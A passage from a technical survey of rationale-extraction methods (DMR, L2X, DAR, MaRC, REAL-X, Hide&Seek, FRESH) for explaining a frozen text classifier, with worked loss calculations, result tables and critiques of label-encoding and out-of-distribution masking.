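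The third column measures class-level sufficiency on the teacher, so it is more relevant to grounding than the student's agreement with the teacher, which Chen and colleagues do not report. The teacher did not train with the selector, so it could not have learned a private code, and ten words that reproduce its class must contain something it responds to. But Chen and colleagues did not measure what happens when the ten words are removed from the review. They also gave no figures for ten random words, so we can't tell how much of the 90.8% is due to the selector.

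The human results also look good, since people shown full reviews in an earlier study matched the model's class 83.3% of the time. However, Chen and colleagues left out reviews whose ten words people judged neutral, which probably raised the score.

### Distribution Matching for Rationalization

*Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combines a teacher's outputs with the true labels. The method, DMR, is based on the idea that a classifier should process a rationale in much the same way as the full text. In their example, "great movie" and "this is a great movie" should produce similar internal features and class probabilities. DMR first trains a teacher on full texts, then trains the selector and predictor with two extra losses.

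The output loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities for the full text and the predictor's for the rationale. The feature loss compares the predictor's internal features when it reads full texts with its features when it reads rationales:

$$L_{\text{feat}} = \|E^x - E^z\|_2 + \sum_{k=2}^{5} \|C_k^x - C_k^z\|_2$$

$E^x$ is the average feature vector over a batch of full texts, and $C_k^x$ is the average of the $k$-th powers of the deviations from $E^x$. $E^z$ and $C_k^z$ are the same quantities for the rationales.

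Both sets of features come from the student's predictor, so this loss does not compare the student's internal steps with the teacher's. It also compares batches rather than individual texts. Suppose a feature is 0.9 for one review and 0.1 for another, but 0.1 for the first review's rationale and 0.9 for the second's. All the averages match, so the loss is zero, even though each rationale has the other review's feature value.

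The two networks minimise different totals:

$$\text{predictor: } L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{feat}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{out}} \qquad\quad \text{selector: } L_{\text{label}} + \Omega(m)$$

where $L_{\text{out}}$ is the output loss and $\Omega$ contains the usual penalties for length and scatter. The matching losses send no gradient to the selector. The selector still learns from the true labels alone, through a predictor that the teacher has helped to train. The gradient calculated above, which moved the selector away from "superb" and towards "drags", is therefore absent from DMR.

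The teacher can still influence the rationales in another way, by supplying the class they should support. Huang and colleagues built DMR on an earlier system, CAR, whose selector receives a class along with the text and looks for words that support it. When comparing DMR with CAR, they gave the selector the true class, as CAR does, but they say DMR can use the teacher's predicted class instead. The selector would then look for words that support the teacher's prediction even when it was wrong, but these need not be the words that led the teacher to that prediction.

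DMR's rationales overlapped more with human annotations than CAR's did on all three beer-review aspects and all three hotel-review aspects. For beer, F1 rose from 59.9 to 64.7 on appearance, from 40.1 to 54.3 on aroma and from 50.9 to 51.7 on palate. DMR also kept more of the text on aroma (11.7%, against 10.3%), which may account for some of the gain. For hotels, F1 rose by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

Huang and colleagues tested what each loss contributed by removing the feature loss first, then the output loss as well. The table shows F1 against human-marked rationales at two of the four rationale lengths they tried.

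| Share of text kept | Aspect | Neither loss | Output loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 12% | Appearance | 59.6 | 61.7 | 66.1 |
| | Aroma | 50.0 | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| | Palate | 49.8 | 50.9 | 53.6 |
| About 16% | Appearance | 59.4 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| | Aroma | 36.8 | 52.3 | 53.4 |
| | Palate | 42.7 | 43.2 | 51.4 |

(For the first row's middle value, the paper prints 63.5, but the precision and recall beside it give 61.7.)

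The output loss helped in all twelve combinations of rationale length and aspect, by a median of 1.9 points, and the feature loss then added a median of 3.1. The jump from 36.8 to 52.3 for aroma is probably misleading. Without either loss, the system scored 50.0 with shorter rationales and 52.2 with longer ones, so the 36.8 looks like a failed training run. Huang and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the smallest gains could be noise, though improvement in all twelve cases is unlikely to be chance.

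None of DMR's results measures closeness to the teacher. The comparisons with earlier systems and the ablations all measure overlap with human annotations. Another test measures how well the rationales predict the true label. F1 was 90.3 from rationales and 91.7 from full texts for appearance, 85.8 and 86.2 for aroma, and 81.4 and 80.5 for palate. A selector that receives the class could reach such scores by encoding the class in its choice of words, so they are weak evidence even that the selected text supports the true label.

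Huang and colleagues present matching as a way to make rationales more faithful, but their results instead support the claim that a predictor with some knowledge of full texts helps the selector find the words people would mark.

### What a matched output leaves open

The review with two cues is as much a problem for this loss as for the measure of agreement. If "excellent" and "five stars" always appear together, selecting either can bring the loss to zero, so training doesn't favor "excellent", the cue the teacher uses.

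The loss does favour the teacher's evidence when one cue sometimes appears without the other. In the earlier set of 1,000 reviews, 480 contain both cues, 480 contain neither, and each cue appears alone in 20. A student that uses "excellent" can reach a loss of zero. If a predictor sees only "five stars", its best output is the teacher's average for reviews containing that phrase, 0.85, which gives an average loss of 0.057 on those reviews. Over 90% of this loss comes from the 20 reviews in which "five stars" appears without "excellent".

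A difference of 0.057 may be too small to correct a poor early choice by the selector. Suppose the predictor has trained only on "five stars" and outputs 0.5 when it first receives "excellent". Its divergence from the teacher's 0.88 is 0.33, so the selector will keep choosing "five stars". Changing the target therefore does not remove the interlocking problem. A2R's matching term does address interlocking, but it does not use an already trained teacher.

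Label encoding remains possible when the target changes from true labels to the teacher's predictions. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues proved their basic result for tasks in which the text fully determines the class. A frozen teacher's predicted class always meets this condition, though true labels may not. The paper also extends the result to uncertain classes, because each possible mask can stand for a different set of probabilities. A selector that keeps one token out of 256 has 256 possible choices, enough to tell the predictor the teacher's probability to within 0.2 percentage points. Matching exact probabilities may even reward a more detailed code than matching labels does.

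L2X can fail in this way. Jethani and colleagues trained it to recognise handwritten digits from a single pixel, and it was right 96.0% of the time. They then tested the selected pixels on a separate network, which had been trained on random subsets of pixels and so had not learned the code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about chance for ten digits. L2X was trained on true labels here, but the same code would work for a teacher's classes.

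The single pixel is an extreme case, and the film-review results show that L2X does not always depend on a code. On chest X-rays with two classes, however, L2X could select ten larger patches, and accuracy still fell from 75.0% to 54.0% in the same kind of check. When two radiologists ranked four methods by whether their selections gave enough information for a diagnosis, L2X came last on average.

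This problem is easy to miss in the mathematics of L2X because $P(Y \mid X_S)$ can mean two things. It can be the teacher's average output over all texts that contain the selected words, or only over those for which the selector chose these words. The derivation requires the first meaning, but joint training fits the predictor to the second. In the punctuation example, with the teacher's class in place of the label, about half of all reviews with a comma are positive, so a comma should leave an uncertainty of 0.69. Among the reviews for which the selector chose the comma, however, the uncertainty is only 0.28, as before. Ellinson and colleagues prove more generally that the usual loss can be lower when the selector leaves out features that matter.

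They tested this on three artificial datasets in which each input is eleven random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh decides which of the others determine the class. This eleventh number, the switch, always matters, but L2X selected it in about 58% of cases and INVASE, a similar method, in about 51%. Both methods replace dropped features with zero, so the pair of networks can use a zero to mean "positive" and keep the switch only when it is negative, or the other way round. In an earlier test on the same datasets, Jethani and colleagues found that L2X selected the switch in 24%, 31% and 62% of cases.

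The original L2X experiments could hardly have exposed this failure. Chen and colleagues included a dataset with a switch feature and scored each method by the median rank it gave the important features. Each example had five important features, so the best possible median was 3. A method that ranked the switch last out of ten and the other four important features first to fourth would also have a median of 3.

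Two partial remedies keep the selector and predictor design. Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on random selections, independently of the selector, so it can't learn the selector's code. Their method always found the switch, and on the digits its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% in the check with the separate network. But random selections didn't work for Liu and colleagues on beer reviews, where most words are irrelevant, so the method may not work on long texts.

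The other remedy is to fill the gaps randomly instead of with zeros, as Ellinson and colleagues do, which makes the pattern of gaps harder to recognise. Their method also found the switch in nearly every case. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022) tested random filling on images that paired a digit with an item of clothing. The label was the digit, so pixels from the clothing could help only as a code. At a realistic rationale size, fewer clothing pixels were selected with random filling than with zeros. Both remedies make the predictor's output depend more on the content of the rationale, but the student could still use "five stars" where the teacher uses "excellent".

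### The teacher's outputs, the true labels or both

Senetaire and colleagues classify methods by the target and by whether the predictor trains with the selector. Their four cases are:

| Target | Predictor trains with the selector | Predictor stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Builds a new classifier that explains itself, as in the 2016 method | Explains the selector and predictor together |
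| Teacher's outputs | Trains a surrogate for the teacher, as in L2X | Explains the teacher directly, with the teacher as predictor |

They recommend using the model's outputs as the target when the model is a black box that nobody can change. But all the experiments with their own method used true labels, so those experiments do not show how much the choice of target matters.

The gradient gives some idea of when the choice between labels and teacher predictions matters. Averaged over many similar texts, the label loss pulls $f_1$ towards the true frequency of class 1, while the matching loss pulls it towards $h_1$. These targets differ systematically only where the teacher's probabilities are wrong. Elsewhere, the teacher's only advantage is that its outputs are less noisy than individual labels. The student therefore has few chances to learn what is peculiar to an accurate teacher, and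 for the same reason the teacher's errors are the most informative test set.

Outputs from a very confident teacher are nearly identical to hard labels, so Dai and Goebel soften both networks' class probabilities with a temperature before matching them.

Many systems combine the two targets. If the loss against the teacher's predictions has weight $\alpha$ and the label loss has weight $1 - \alpha$, the student in effect learns a single target, $\alpha h + (1-\alpha) y$, where $y$ gives the true class a probability of 1. In the example with rationales A and B, equal weights give a target of (0.9, 0.1). The total loss is 0.096 for A and 0.112 for B, so training still favours A. It favours B only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.55.

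Mixing has a larger effect where the teacher is wrong. Suppose the teacher gives sarcastic reviews a probability of 0.8 for "positive", although 90% of them are negative. With equal weights, the average target is 0.45, so a student that learns it perfectly classifies these reviews as negative. The student has corrected the error that an auditor would want explained, and its selector has learned to find words that support the correction. For the student to reproduce the teacher's class, the teacher's weight $\alpha$ would have to be above about 0.57. This threshold depends on the teacher and the kind of text, so $\alpha = 1$ is the only setting that is always safe for an audit.

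If the student will replace the teacher, mixing in the labels makes more sense, because they can correct the teacher's mistakes. The studies here don't compare the two approaches directly, since L2X uses only the teacher's outputs and DMR always includes the labels. The closest evidence is Eshbaugh's insurance-cost test, in which a linear model predicted the costs less accurately when trained to imitate a network than when trained on the costs themselves.

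The teacher can also produce outputs for any text, including edited texts that no person has labelled. In the set of 1,000 reviews, someone could copy each review that contains "excellent", delete that word from the copy, and add the copy to the set with the teacher's output for it. "Five stars" would then appear without "excellent" about half the time, and the average loss of relying on "five stars" would rise from 0.057 to about 0.33. In real data, nobody knows beforehand which words to delete, and a teacher may respond oddly to texts with missing words.

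## Testing the rationale on the frozen teacher

Matching outputs gives the selector the teacher's prediction for a whole text, but no information about how the teacher responds to particular words. A second way of using the teacher provides that information. During training, the teacher receives the rationale itself, and the selector's loss is low if the teacher then gives the required class, $c$:

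$$L_{\text{test}} = -\log h_c(m \odot x)$$

The teacher $h$ is frozen, so this loss changes only the selector. With two classes, let $v$ be the teacher's log-odds for class $c$ when it receives the rationale. The gradient for word $t$ is then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial m_t} = \big(h_c(m \odot x) - 1\big)\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial m_t}$$

The gradient here has a similar form to that of the matching loss, but its last factor describes how the teacher, instead of the student's predictor, responds to the word.

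In the review with two cues, the teacher gives "positive" a probability of 0.88 if it receives "excellent" and 0.12 if it receives only "five stars", so the losses are 0.13 and 2.13. Because the teacher receives one cue without the other, this loss can separate two cues that always appear together, which matching could not do.

### DAR

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, added such a loss to the usual selector and predictor. Their method, DAR, first trains a classifier $h$ on full texts and their true labels, then freezes it. The selector and the student's predictor $f$ then train together on

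$$L_{\text{DAR}} = -\log f_y(m \odot x) - \log h_y(m \odot x) + \Omega(m)$$

where $y$ is the true class and $\Omega$ penalises scattered selections and any departure from a target length. The first term trains both of the student's networks, while the second trains only the selector.

The method addresses what Liu and colleagues call rationale shift, in which the predictor is accurate on rationales whose meaning has drifted from that of the text. In an example they chose to illustrate the problem, a beer review complains that "stale cereal grains dominate", but the selector keeps only a dash, which the predictor has learned to treat as the sign of a negative review.

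Suppose this predictor gives the right class a probability of 0.90 given the dash, but only 0.50 given the phrase about stale grains, which it has not seen before. The frozen classifier never learned the code, so suppose it gives the right class 0.50 given the dash and 0.95 given the phrase.

| Rationale | Loss from the predictor | Loss from the frozen classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dash | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
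| The phrase | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

Without the frozen classifier, the selector would keep choosing the dash. Adding the classifier makes the phrase's total slightly lower than the dash's, and once the selector starts choosing the phrase, the predictor can learn to use it. DAR's classifier finishes learning before the student begins. The extra predictor in A2R serves a similar purpose, but it learns alongside the student, so a bad start can affect both.

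As evidence of rationale shift, Liu and colleagues trained a standard selector and predictor on hotel reviews, then gave the predictor full reviews. It recognised 66.4% of the positive reviews for location, 1.0% for service and none for cleanliness, although it did well on rationales. They conclude that the predictor had learned peculiarities of the rationales. They may be right, but the predictor had only received about a tenth of each review in training, so it could also have failed because full reviews were unfamiliar. In five runs on the service ratings with different settings, those whose predictors did better on full reviews also produced rationales closer to the ones humans marked. This supports their interpretation, though five runs are not many.

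Liu and colleagues start from the fact that a full text contains at least as much information about the label as any part of it, $H(Y \mid X) \le H(Y \mid Z)$, so an ideal predictor should do at least as well on full texts. They then state as a theorem that if every loss reaches its ideal value, the student's predictor gives the same output for the full text as for the rationale. The printed proof does not seem to establish this, because its premises fix the classifier's output on full texts and rationales, and the predictor's output on rationales, but do not constrain the predictor's output on full texts. In the experiments, DAR's predictor performed well on full texts in most cases without having trained on them, so the conclusion may often hold for some other reason.

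DAR's rationales were much closer to human annotations than those of earlier methods. The table shows F1 on beer reviews. In the last two rows, the predictor first trained for 20 epochs on the opening sentence of each review, the same misleading start after which A2R had failed on the palate aspect.

| Test | Standard method | A2R | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 72.8 | 72.9 | 79.8 |
| Aroma | 65.9 | 70.0 | 74.4 |
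| Palate | 51.0 | 58.0 | 66.6 |
| Aroma, misled predictor | 11.0 | 46.3 | 74.2 |
| Palate, misled predictor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 59.8 |

The comparison is not exact because the first two methods selected whole sentences here, while DAR selected words. When Liu and colleagues re-ran A2R with word selection, it scored 72.5, 63.2 and 57.4 on the first three tests. On hotel reviews, DAR beat the standard method by 6.5 to 9.3 points.

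In another experiment, the selector was trained to encode the label before joint training on palate. It learned to keep the first token of positive reviews and drop it from negative ones, and this training continued until it did so correctly for 75.5% of reviews. The standard student was then 87.6% accurate, with an F1 of 8.8, while DAR's student was 78.6% accurate, with an F1 of 49.7. The frozen classifier therefore kept the student from depending on this code, but lowered accuracy by nine points. Results with BERT were similar but less extreme. On appearance, the standard method was 92.1% accurate with an F1 of 20.5, and DAR was 89.9% accurate with an F1 of 72.8.

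Liu and colleagues tuned the models by hand under a single random seed, so small differences mean little, though gains of 50 points are hard to explain that way. A bigger limitation for grounding is that they report only accuracy and overlap with human marks. They consider the rationales faithful by design because the predictor receives nothing else, so they focus on plausibility. They use the frozen classifier to help train the student, not as the model they want to explain, and do not report how often it gives a rationale the same class as the full text or how its output changes when the rationale is removed.

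### Which class the teacher should give

DAR's target is the true label, which makes little difference when the teacher also predicts that label. But when the teacher is wrong, the loss rewards words that make it reverse its decision. If the teacher had classified the film review with the superb leads as negative, DAR would still favour "leads are superb" and "left smiling", and an auditor would get a rationale for the opposite class.

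Setting $c$ to the class that the teacher predicts from the full text fixes this, because $L_{\text{test}}$ then rewards rationales that are sufficient for the teacher's decision. In an audit, the student's own loss should use that class too. Otherwise, the two terms will have different target classes on the texts where the teacher is wrong.

A target that consists only of a class still has a drawback, because it rewards more confidence than the teacher had. If the teacher gives the full review 0.70 for "positive", a rationale that gets 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, while one that reproduces the 0.70 has a loss of 0.36. The selector will therefore leave out "drags", even if that word is why the teacher was unsure. Comparing the teacher's two outputs avoids this:

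$$L_{\text{self}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(h(x)\,\|\,h(m \odot x)\big)$$

This loss is 0 for the rationale that reproduces the teacher's probability of 0.70, and 0.78 for the rationale that gets 0.99. The class-only loss is better if the rationale only needs to support the teacher's decision, and the divergence is better if it should also account for the teacher's uncertainty.

### Selectors for a classifier that already exists

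If the aim is to explain the teacher, the student doesn't need its own predictor, because the teacher can make the prediction from the rationale. Stalder and colleagues (2022) take this approach for images, training one network, the Explainer, to produce masks for a frozen classifier. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) describe the method and extend it to sequences of tokens in *What You Read is What You Classify*.

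The Explainer outputs a separate mask for every class, with values between 0 and 1. The masks for the input's true classes are combined into one mask, $m$, by taking the largest value at each position. The loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{class}}\big(h(m \odot x)\big) + \frac{\lambda_e}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar h_c \log \bar h_c + \lambda_a L_{\text{area}} + \lambda_{tv} L_{\text{smooth}}, \qquad \bar h = h\big((1-m) \odot x\big)$$

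The first part is the teacher's error on the input that the mask keeps. The second is lowest when the teacher's output for the rest of the input is spread evenly over all $C$ classes, so it trains the Explainer to keep everything informative. DAR has no such term, so its rationales can leave out evidence that repeats what they already contain. A mask that hides nothing would make both parts low, because the teacher would receive the whole input in the first and a blank one in the second. The area term therefore limits the size of the mask, and the last term discourages abrupt changes between neighbours. The target is again the true label, though the teacher's predicted class could be used instead.

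Multiplying a pixel by a mask value of 0.25 darkens it, but a token is an entry in a vocabulary and can't be scaled this way. Berman and colleagues therefore split the frozen classifier after its embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, and multiply the vector by the mask value. With a mask value of 0.25, the vector for "apple" keeps its direction but becomes a quarter as long. They argue that the token keeps its meaning and only loses influence. This is plausible, although many language models rescale vectors to a standard length, which could undo some of the shortening.

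The experiment used DNA rather than ordinary text. The frozen classifier assigned sequences of about 250 six-letter tokens to one of 4 superkingdoms, 55 phyla and 1,878 genera. The table shows its balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

| Input to the frozen classifier | Superkingdom (%) | Phylum (%) | Genus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 99.1 | 97.4 | 71.7 |
| Soft mask | 98.4 | 95.5 | 69.9 |
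| Complement of the soft mask | 46.7 | 28.2 | 5.7 |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4 | 52.6 | 40.9 |
| Kept stretches, classified separately | 70.0 | 49.9 | 36.3 |
| Dropped stretches, classified separately | 47.1 | 31.7 | 9.6 |

The soft masks hardly reduced accuracy, but they also hid little. The average mask value was 0.73, and about two thirds of all values were above 0.5. Rounding removed the remaining third of the tokens, and accuracy for superkingdoms fell by 22 points. A reader who saw only the kept tokens would therefore miss some of what the classifier was using.

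The blanks that rounding creates could also have caused the drop. The separate stretches contain no blanks and did no better, which is evidence against this explanation. But the kept stretches were only about 51 tokens long on average, so they were also unlike the sequences the classifier was trained on. The results don't show how the classifier does with a random two thirds of the tokens, which would be a helpful comparison.

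The Explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes to train. It then produced masks for 103,638 test sequences in 20 minutes, whereas LIME took 26 seconds for one sequence at one taxonomic level.

### A separate search for every text

The alternative to a trained selector is to search for a new mask each time someone wants an explanation. MaRC, the method in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, does this by gradient descent on the mask itself, with the classifier fixed. It blends the text with an uninformative input $b$:

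$$\tilde x = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot b, \qquad \tilde x^{c} = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot b$$

For text, $b$ is a row of padding tokens, which extend short texts to a standard length. Padding appears in training regardless of a text's content or class, so the classifier should have learned to treat it as uninformative.

MaRC searches for a small mask that makes the chosen class likely given $\tilde x$ and unlikely given the complement $\tilde x^{c}$. The chosen class can be the classifier's prediction, so the same method can explain errors.

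MaRC favours phrases over scattered words through the way it computes the mask. Each word $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and the mask value for word $j$ is

$$m_j = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-(i-j)^2/\sigma_i}\Big)$$

Suppose "superb" has a weight of 3 and a width of 4, and the words around it have weights of −1 and widths near zero. "Superb" then gets a mask value of 0.95, and words one, two and three places away get 0.79, 0.53 and 0.34. Another term rewards large widths, but a width can stay small if the evidence has a sharp boundary.

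On film reviews with a BERT classifier, MaRC's masks overlapped more with human marks than those of the other attribution methods tested, with an F1 of 0.473 against 0.436 for the runner-up. Its average sufficiency was 0.028 and its comprehensiveness 0.518. Sampling Shapley values, a method that adds words in random order and records how the output changes, did better on both, at −0.015 and 0.728. Without the term for the complement, MaRC's comprehensiveness fell to 0.304. A mask that only has to preserve the class thus tends to miss a good deal of the evidence. (These scores use the probability of the true class, so they say less about the reviews that the classifier got wrong.)

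A search can take two to three minutes per text, which is too slow for large collections, but the resulting mask depends only on that text and the classifier. A trained selector has to generalise from its training texts, so it can pick the wrong words in an unusual one. It can also learn a trick that works on many texts, whereas a separate search starts afresh for each text. However, each search runs for hundreds of steps, during which it can find a combination of words that scores well with the classifier by chance.

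### Matching the teacher's internal activations

Two very different inputs can produce the same output from a classifier, so a rationale may get the right class for the wrong reason. Activation matching, a method from 2025, therefore also compares the teacher's internal activations, the values that its units take while it processes an input. In general form, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{act}} = \sum_{\ell} D\big(a_\ell(x),\, a_\ell(m \odot x)\big)$$

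where $a_\ell$ stands for the activations in layer $\ell$ and $D$ measures how far apart they are. DMR's feature loss compared averages of the student's features over a batch. This loss compares the teacher's own features for the same input, with and without the mask, so it comes closer to testing whether the rationale leads to the same computation.

Most activations may have nothing to do with the decision, which is a problem for the loss. Suppose a layer has three units and only the first affects the output. The full review produces (2.0, 1.5, −1.0). The word "excellent" alone produces (2.0, 0.1, −0.2), which leaves the output unchanged, while a long passage about the plot produces (0.5, 1.4, −0.9). The squared distances from the full review are 2.60 for "excellent" and 2.27 for the plot passage, so the plot passage has the lower loss.

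Weighting each unit by its effect on the output would correct this. Without that weighting, the loss favours keeping whatever makes the text look complete, which makes it harder to keep the rationale short. The attention scores that Chlenski and colleagues compared had the same weakness.

### Inputs the teacher never trained on

All of these methods depend on the teacher's output for a text with most of its words missing. But the teacher was trained on whole texts, and nothing in its training determined what it should output for three words surrounded by blanks. That output may reflect how the teacher uses "superb" in a review, or it may be an accident of how the network generalizes to inputs unlike those it was trained on.

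Neural networks can behave erratically on such inputs. The MaRC paper cites experiments in which image classifiers confidently classified images that looked like random noise, or changed their prediction after an almost invisible change to an image. The hotel experiment in the DAR paper may show the same mismatch in reverse, since a predictor trained on fragments classified nearly every full review as negative.

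Training makes the problem worse because it searches for selections with a low loss. The nineteen-word film review has 524,288 possible selections. If the teacher gives a confident "positive" by accident for just one in a thousand, that is over 500 selections, and some of them will be very short. Picking words at random would rarely find one, but training with a length penalty favours short selections that the teacher classifies confidently. Some of the meaningless fragments in the study by Namazov and colleagues may have arisen this way.

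A frozen teacher cannot learn a private code with the selector, which is an advantage over joint training. But the selector can still learn which oddities the teacher already has. If the teacher gives a lone comma 0.95 for "positive" and a lone full stop 0.95 for "negative", the selector can signal the label with these two marks as well as with any code. A frozen teacher doesn't rule out a dominant selector either.

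Masked texts are also easy to tell from whole ones, so someone could train a classifier to rely on acceptable words when a text contains blanks and on something else when it doesn't. An audit that tested the classifier only on masked texts would not detect this.

To limit artefacts, MaRC adds random noise to the input and randomly sets some mask values to 0 or 1 at every step, so that a solution has to work under small changes. Without the noise, F1 fell from 0.473 to 0.454 and comprehensiveness from 0.518 to 0.487, so the noise seems to help a little. But we can't tell from these scores how many artefacts remain, because computing comprehensiveness also means giving the classifier masked text.

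### Requiring an undecided answer to a blank input

Berman and colleagues say the frozen classifier should be used this way only if its output is roughly uniform over the classes when the input sequence is empty or fully masked.

When the condition fails, the selector can leave the rationale empty. If a teacher gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a blank text, for example, the selector can keep no words from any positive review and have a loss of 0.05 on each. Adding "superb" can lower that loss by 0.05 at most, which may be less than the length penalty for one more word. The teacher's positive predictions would then appear to require no evidence, and its negative predictions a great deal.

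The DNA classifier did not meet the condition at first because it averaged the final vectors of all tokens, including hidden ones. Berman and colleagues solved this by applying the mask a second time, just before the averaging. A mask of all ones has no effect at this step, so the classifier's output for whole sequences stays the same.

However, a uniform output is not always right for a blank input. About 50% of the sequences in their data come from eukaryotes, 35% from bacteria, 10% from archaea and 4% from viruses. A classifier with no information about a sequence should ideally output these proportions, not 25% for each. The condition also covers only the blank input, so a teacher that meets it may still make a confident prediction for "on 28".

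### Training on random masks

*Have We Learned to Explain?* deals with the unfamiliar inputs more directly. Since masked inputs lie outside the data on which the original classifier trained, the paper trains a new predictor on inputs with random masks, so that it becomes used to fragments of every kind. With $r$ for a random mask and $g$ for the new predictor, the loss is

$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,r}\big[-\log g_y(r \odot x)\big]$$

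Because $r$ is drawn independently of the text, the pattern of gaps carries no information about the class. The best $g$ therefore outputs the frequency of each class among all texts that contain the visible words. In the punctuation example, this frequency is about one half for a comma, regardless of how the selector uses it.

The paper's method, REAL-X, then freezes $g$ and trains a selector against it. EVAL-X scores explanations from any method with a separate predictor of the same kind, which revealed L2X's single-pixel code.

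A good EVAL-X score rules out codes made of uninformative words, but it does not rule out a dominant selector. A dominant selector will probably score higher than an honest selector that chose less informative words.

Ellinson and colleagues object that random masks make the predictor's task too hard, because it has to make good predictions from every possible subset of the input, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional feature. On their artificial data, REAL-X avoided encoding but selected features less accurately than their own method, Hide&Seek. On one dataset, REAL-X found 82% of the important features, compared with 99% for Hide&Seek. On another, 15% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 4% for Hide&Seek. When they generated labels from real credit card records, whose features are strongly correlated, Hide&Seek had the higher F1 on all six tasks.

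These results are consistent with the objection but don't isolate its effect, because the two methods also differ in how the selector learns, and REAL-X had 17 times as many parameters as Hide&Seek. REAL-X took 76 seconds to run, compared with 5 seconds for Hide&Seek.

On long texts, how the masks are drawn may matter as much as their number. If each of 256 tokens is kept with probability one half, a mask keeps about 128 of them. A mask that keeps 26 or fewer, the length of a typical rationale, will practically never occur, so the predictor will be no better trained on inputs of that length than the original teacher was. Randomly varying the fraction of words kept from text to text would fix that, but not the trouble that irrelevant words caused for random selections on beer reviews.

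### Filling the gaps

Hide&Seek keeps the joint training of selector and predictor but replaces dropped features with random values instead of blanks. Ellinson and colleagues give a condition under which the result looks exactly like real data. Write $x_S$ for the kept features and $\hat x_{\bar S}$ for the replacements. If the replacements follow the distribution that the missing features have given the kept ones, then

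$$p(x_S)\, p(\hat x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = p(x)$$

and a predictor cannot tell which values are real. They conclude that leakage is then impossible.

The argument seems to hold only if the choice of features does not depend on their values. Suppose a selector sees two fair coins and keeps the first if it shows heads, and otherwise keeps the second. If the coin it does not keep is tossed again, the first coin shows heads in the predictor's input 75% of the time instead of 50%. A selector can therefore still influence what the predictor receives. Ellinson and colleagues make the same point about a different way of generating replacements, but do not apply it to this one.

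In practice, Hide&Seek draws each replacement independently from the values the feature takes elsewhere in the data, because the ideal distribution is hard to model. The experiments showed no sign of leakage, and Hide&Seek identified the switch feature in over 99% of cases, even when the features were highly correlated. The experiments did not include text, where the independently drawn words around "superb" would not form a sentence.

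Filling the gaps and averaging over many fillings could also make a frozen teacher's inputs more like its training data, but the choice of filling changes what the test measures. In the set of 1,000 reviews with two cues, the teacher's output depends only on "excellent", which appears in half of all reviews and in 96% of those that contain "five stars". The table shows the teacher's average probability for "positive".

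| What happens to the dropped words | Rationale "excellent" | Rationale "five stars" |
|---|---|---|
| They become blanks | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Independent random words replace them | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Words that fit the rationale replace them | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Realistic fillings make the two rationales almost indistinguishable, because they usually put "excellent" back next to "five stars". A REAL-X predictor trained on the teacher's outputs would also give 0.85, since it learns the teacher's average output over all reviews that contain the phrase. The more natural the input, the more the test measures which words occur together in the data. Blanks separate the cues best here, but only because this invented teacher has a definite rule for every input, including strange ones, which a real teacher may not have.

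For an existing classifier, it makes sense to test the same rationale with the other words replaced by blanks, by padding and by random words. If the teacher predicts the same class each time, the prediction is less likely to be an accident of the replacement. Developers of a new classifier can do better by masking random words during training. The classifier has then been trained on fragments, and the model they explain is the one they deploy.

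## Teaching the selector which words the teacher relies on

The selector can also be trained on a score for each word that estimates how much the word mattered to the teacher's prediction for the whole text. If the scoring method doesn't delete words, the teacher never processes fragments unlike its training data.

Let $a_t$ be 1 if the scoring method counts word $t$ as evidence and 0 otherwise, and let $p_t$ be the probability that the selector keeps the word. The loss is then

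$$L_{\text{word}} = -\sum_t \big[a_t \log p_t + (1-a_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the selector's log-odds for word $t$ is $p_t - a_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the selector keeps the word and $a_t$ is the target. If the selector keeps "drags" with probability 0.3 and the target is 1, the gradient is −0.7, so training makes the selector more likely to keep it. Training doesn't require sampling a mask, and a badly trained predictor can't distort the selector's training, so interlocking does not arise. The quality of the rationale depends heavily on where the targets come from.

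### FRESH

Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, turned this idea into a system called FRESH. It has five steps:

1. Train a BERT classifier on full texts and their true labels.
2. Score every word in each text, using either the classifier's attention weights or its gradients.
3. Turn the scores into labels, by marking either the $k$ words with the highest scores or the unbroken passage of $k$ words with the highest total.
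4. Extract the marked words, or train a separate extractor to predict the marks.
5. Train a new BERT predictor on the extracts and the true labels.

The attention scores come from a layer near the top of the network. They are the attention weights from BERT's classification token, [CLS], to every other token, averaged over the layer's attention heads.

Suppose the scores for the nineteen-word film review are 0.20 for "superb", 0.15 for "smiling", 0.14 for "drags", 0.12 for "thin", 0.08 for "leads", 0.05 for "left" and 0.02 for each other word. The top five words are "superb", "smiling", "drags", "thin" and "leads". The highest-scoring five-word passage is "superb and I left smiling", with a total of 0.44. Although both rules use the same scores, only the first includes the negative words "drags" and "thin" in the rationale.

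The table shows macro-averaged F1 for class predictions when each method keeps the top-scoring words. The 2016 method is Lei and colleagues' selector and predictor, rebuilt with BERT.

| Task and share of text kept | Full text | 2016 method | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences, 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| News topics, 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
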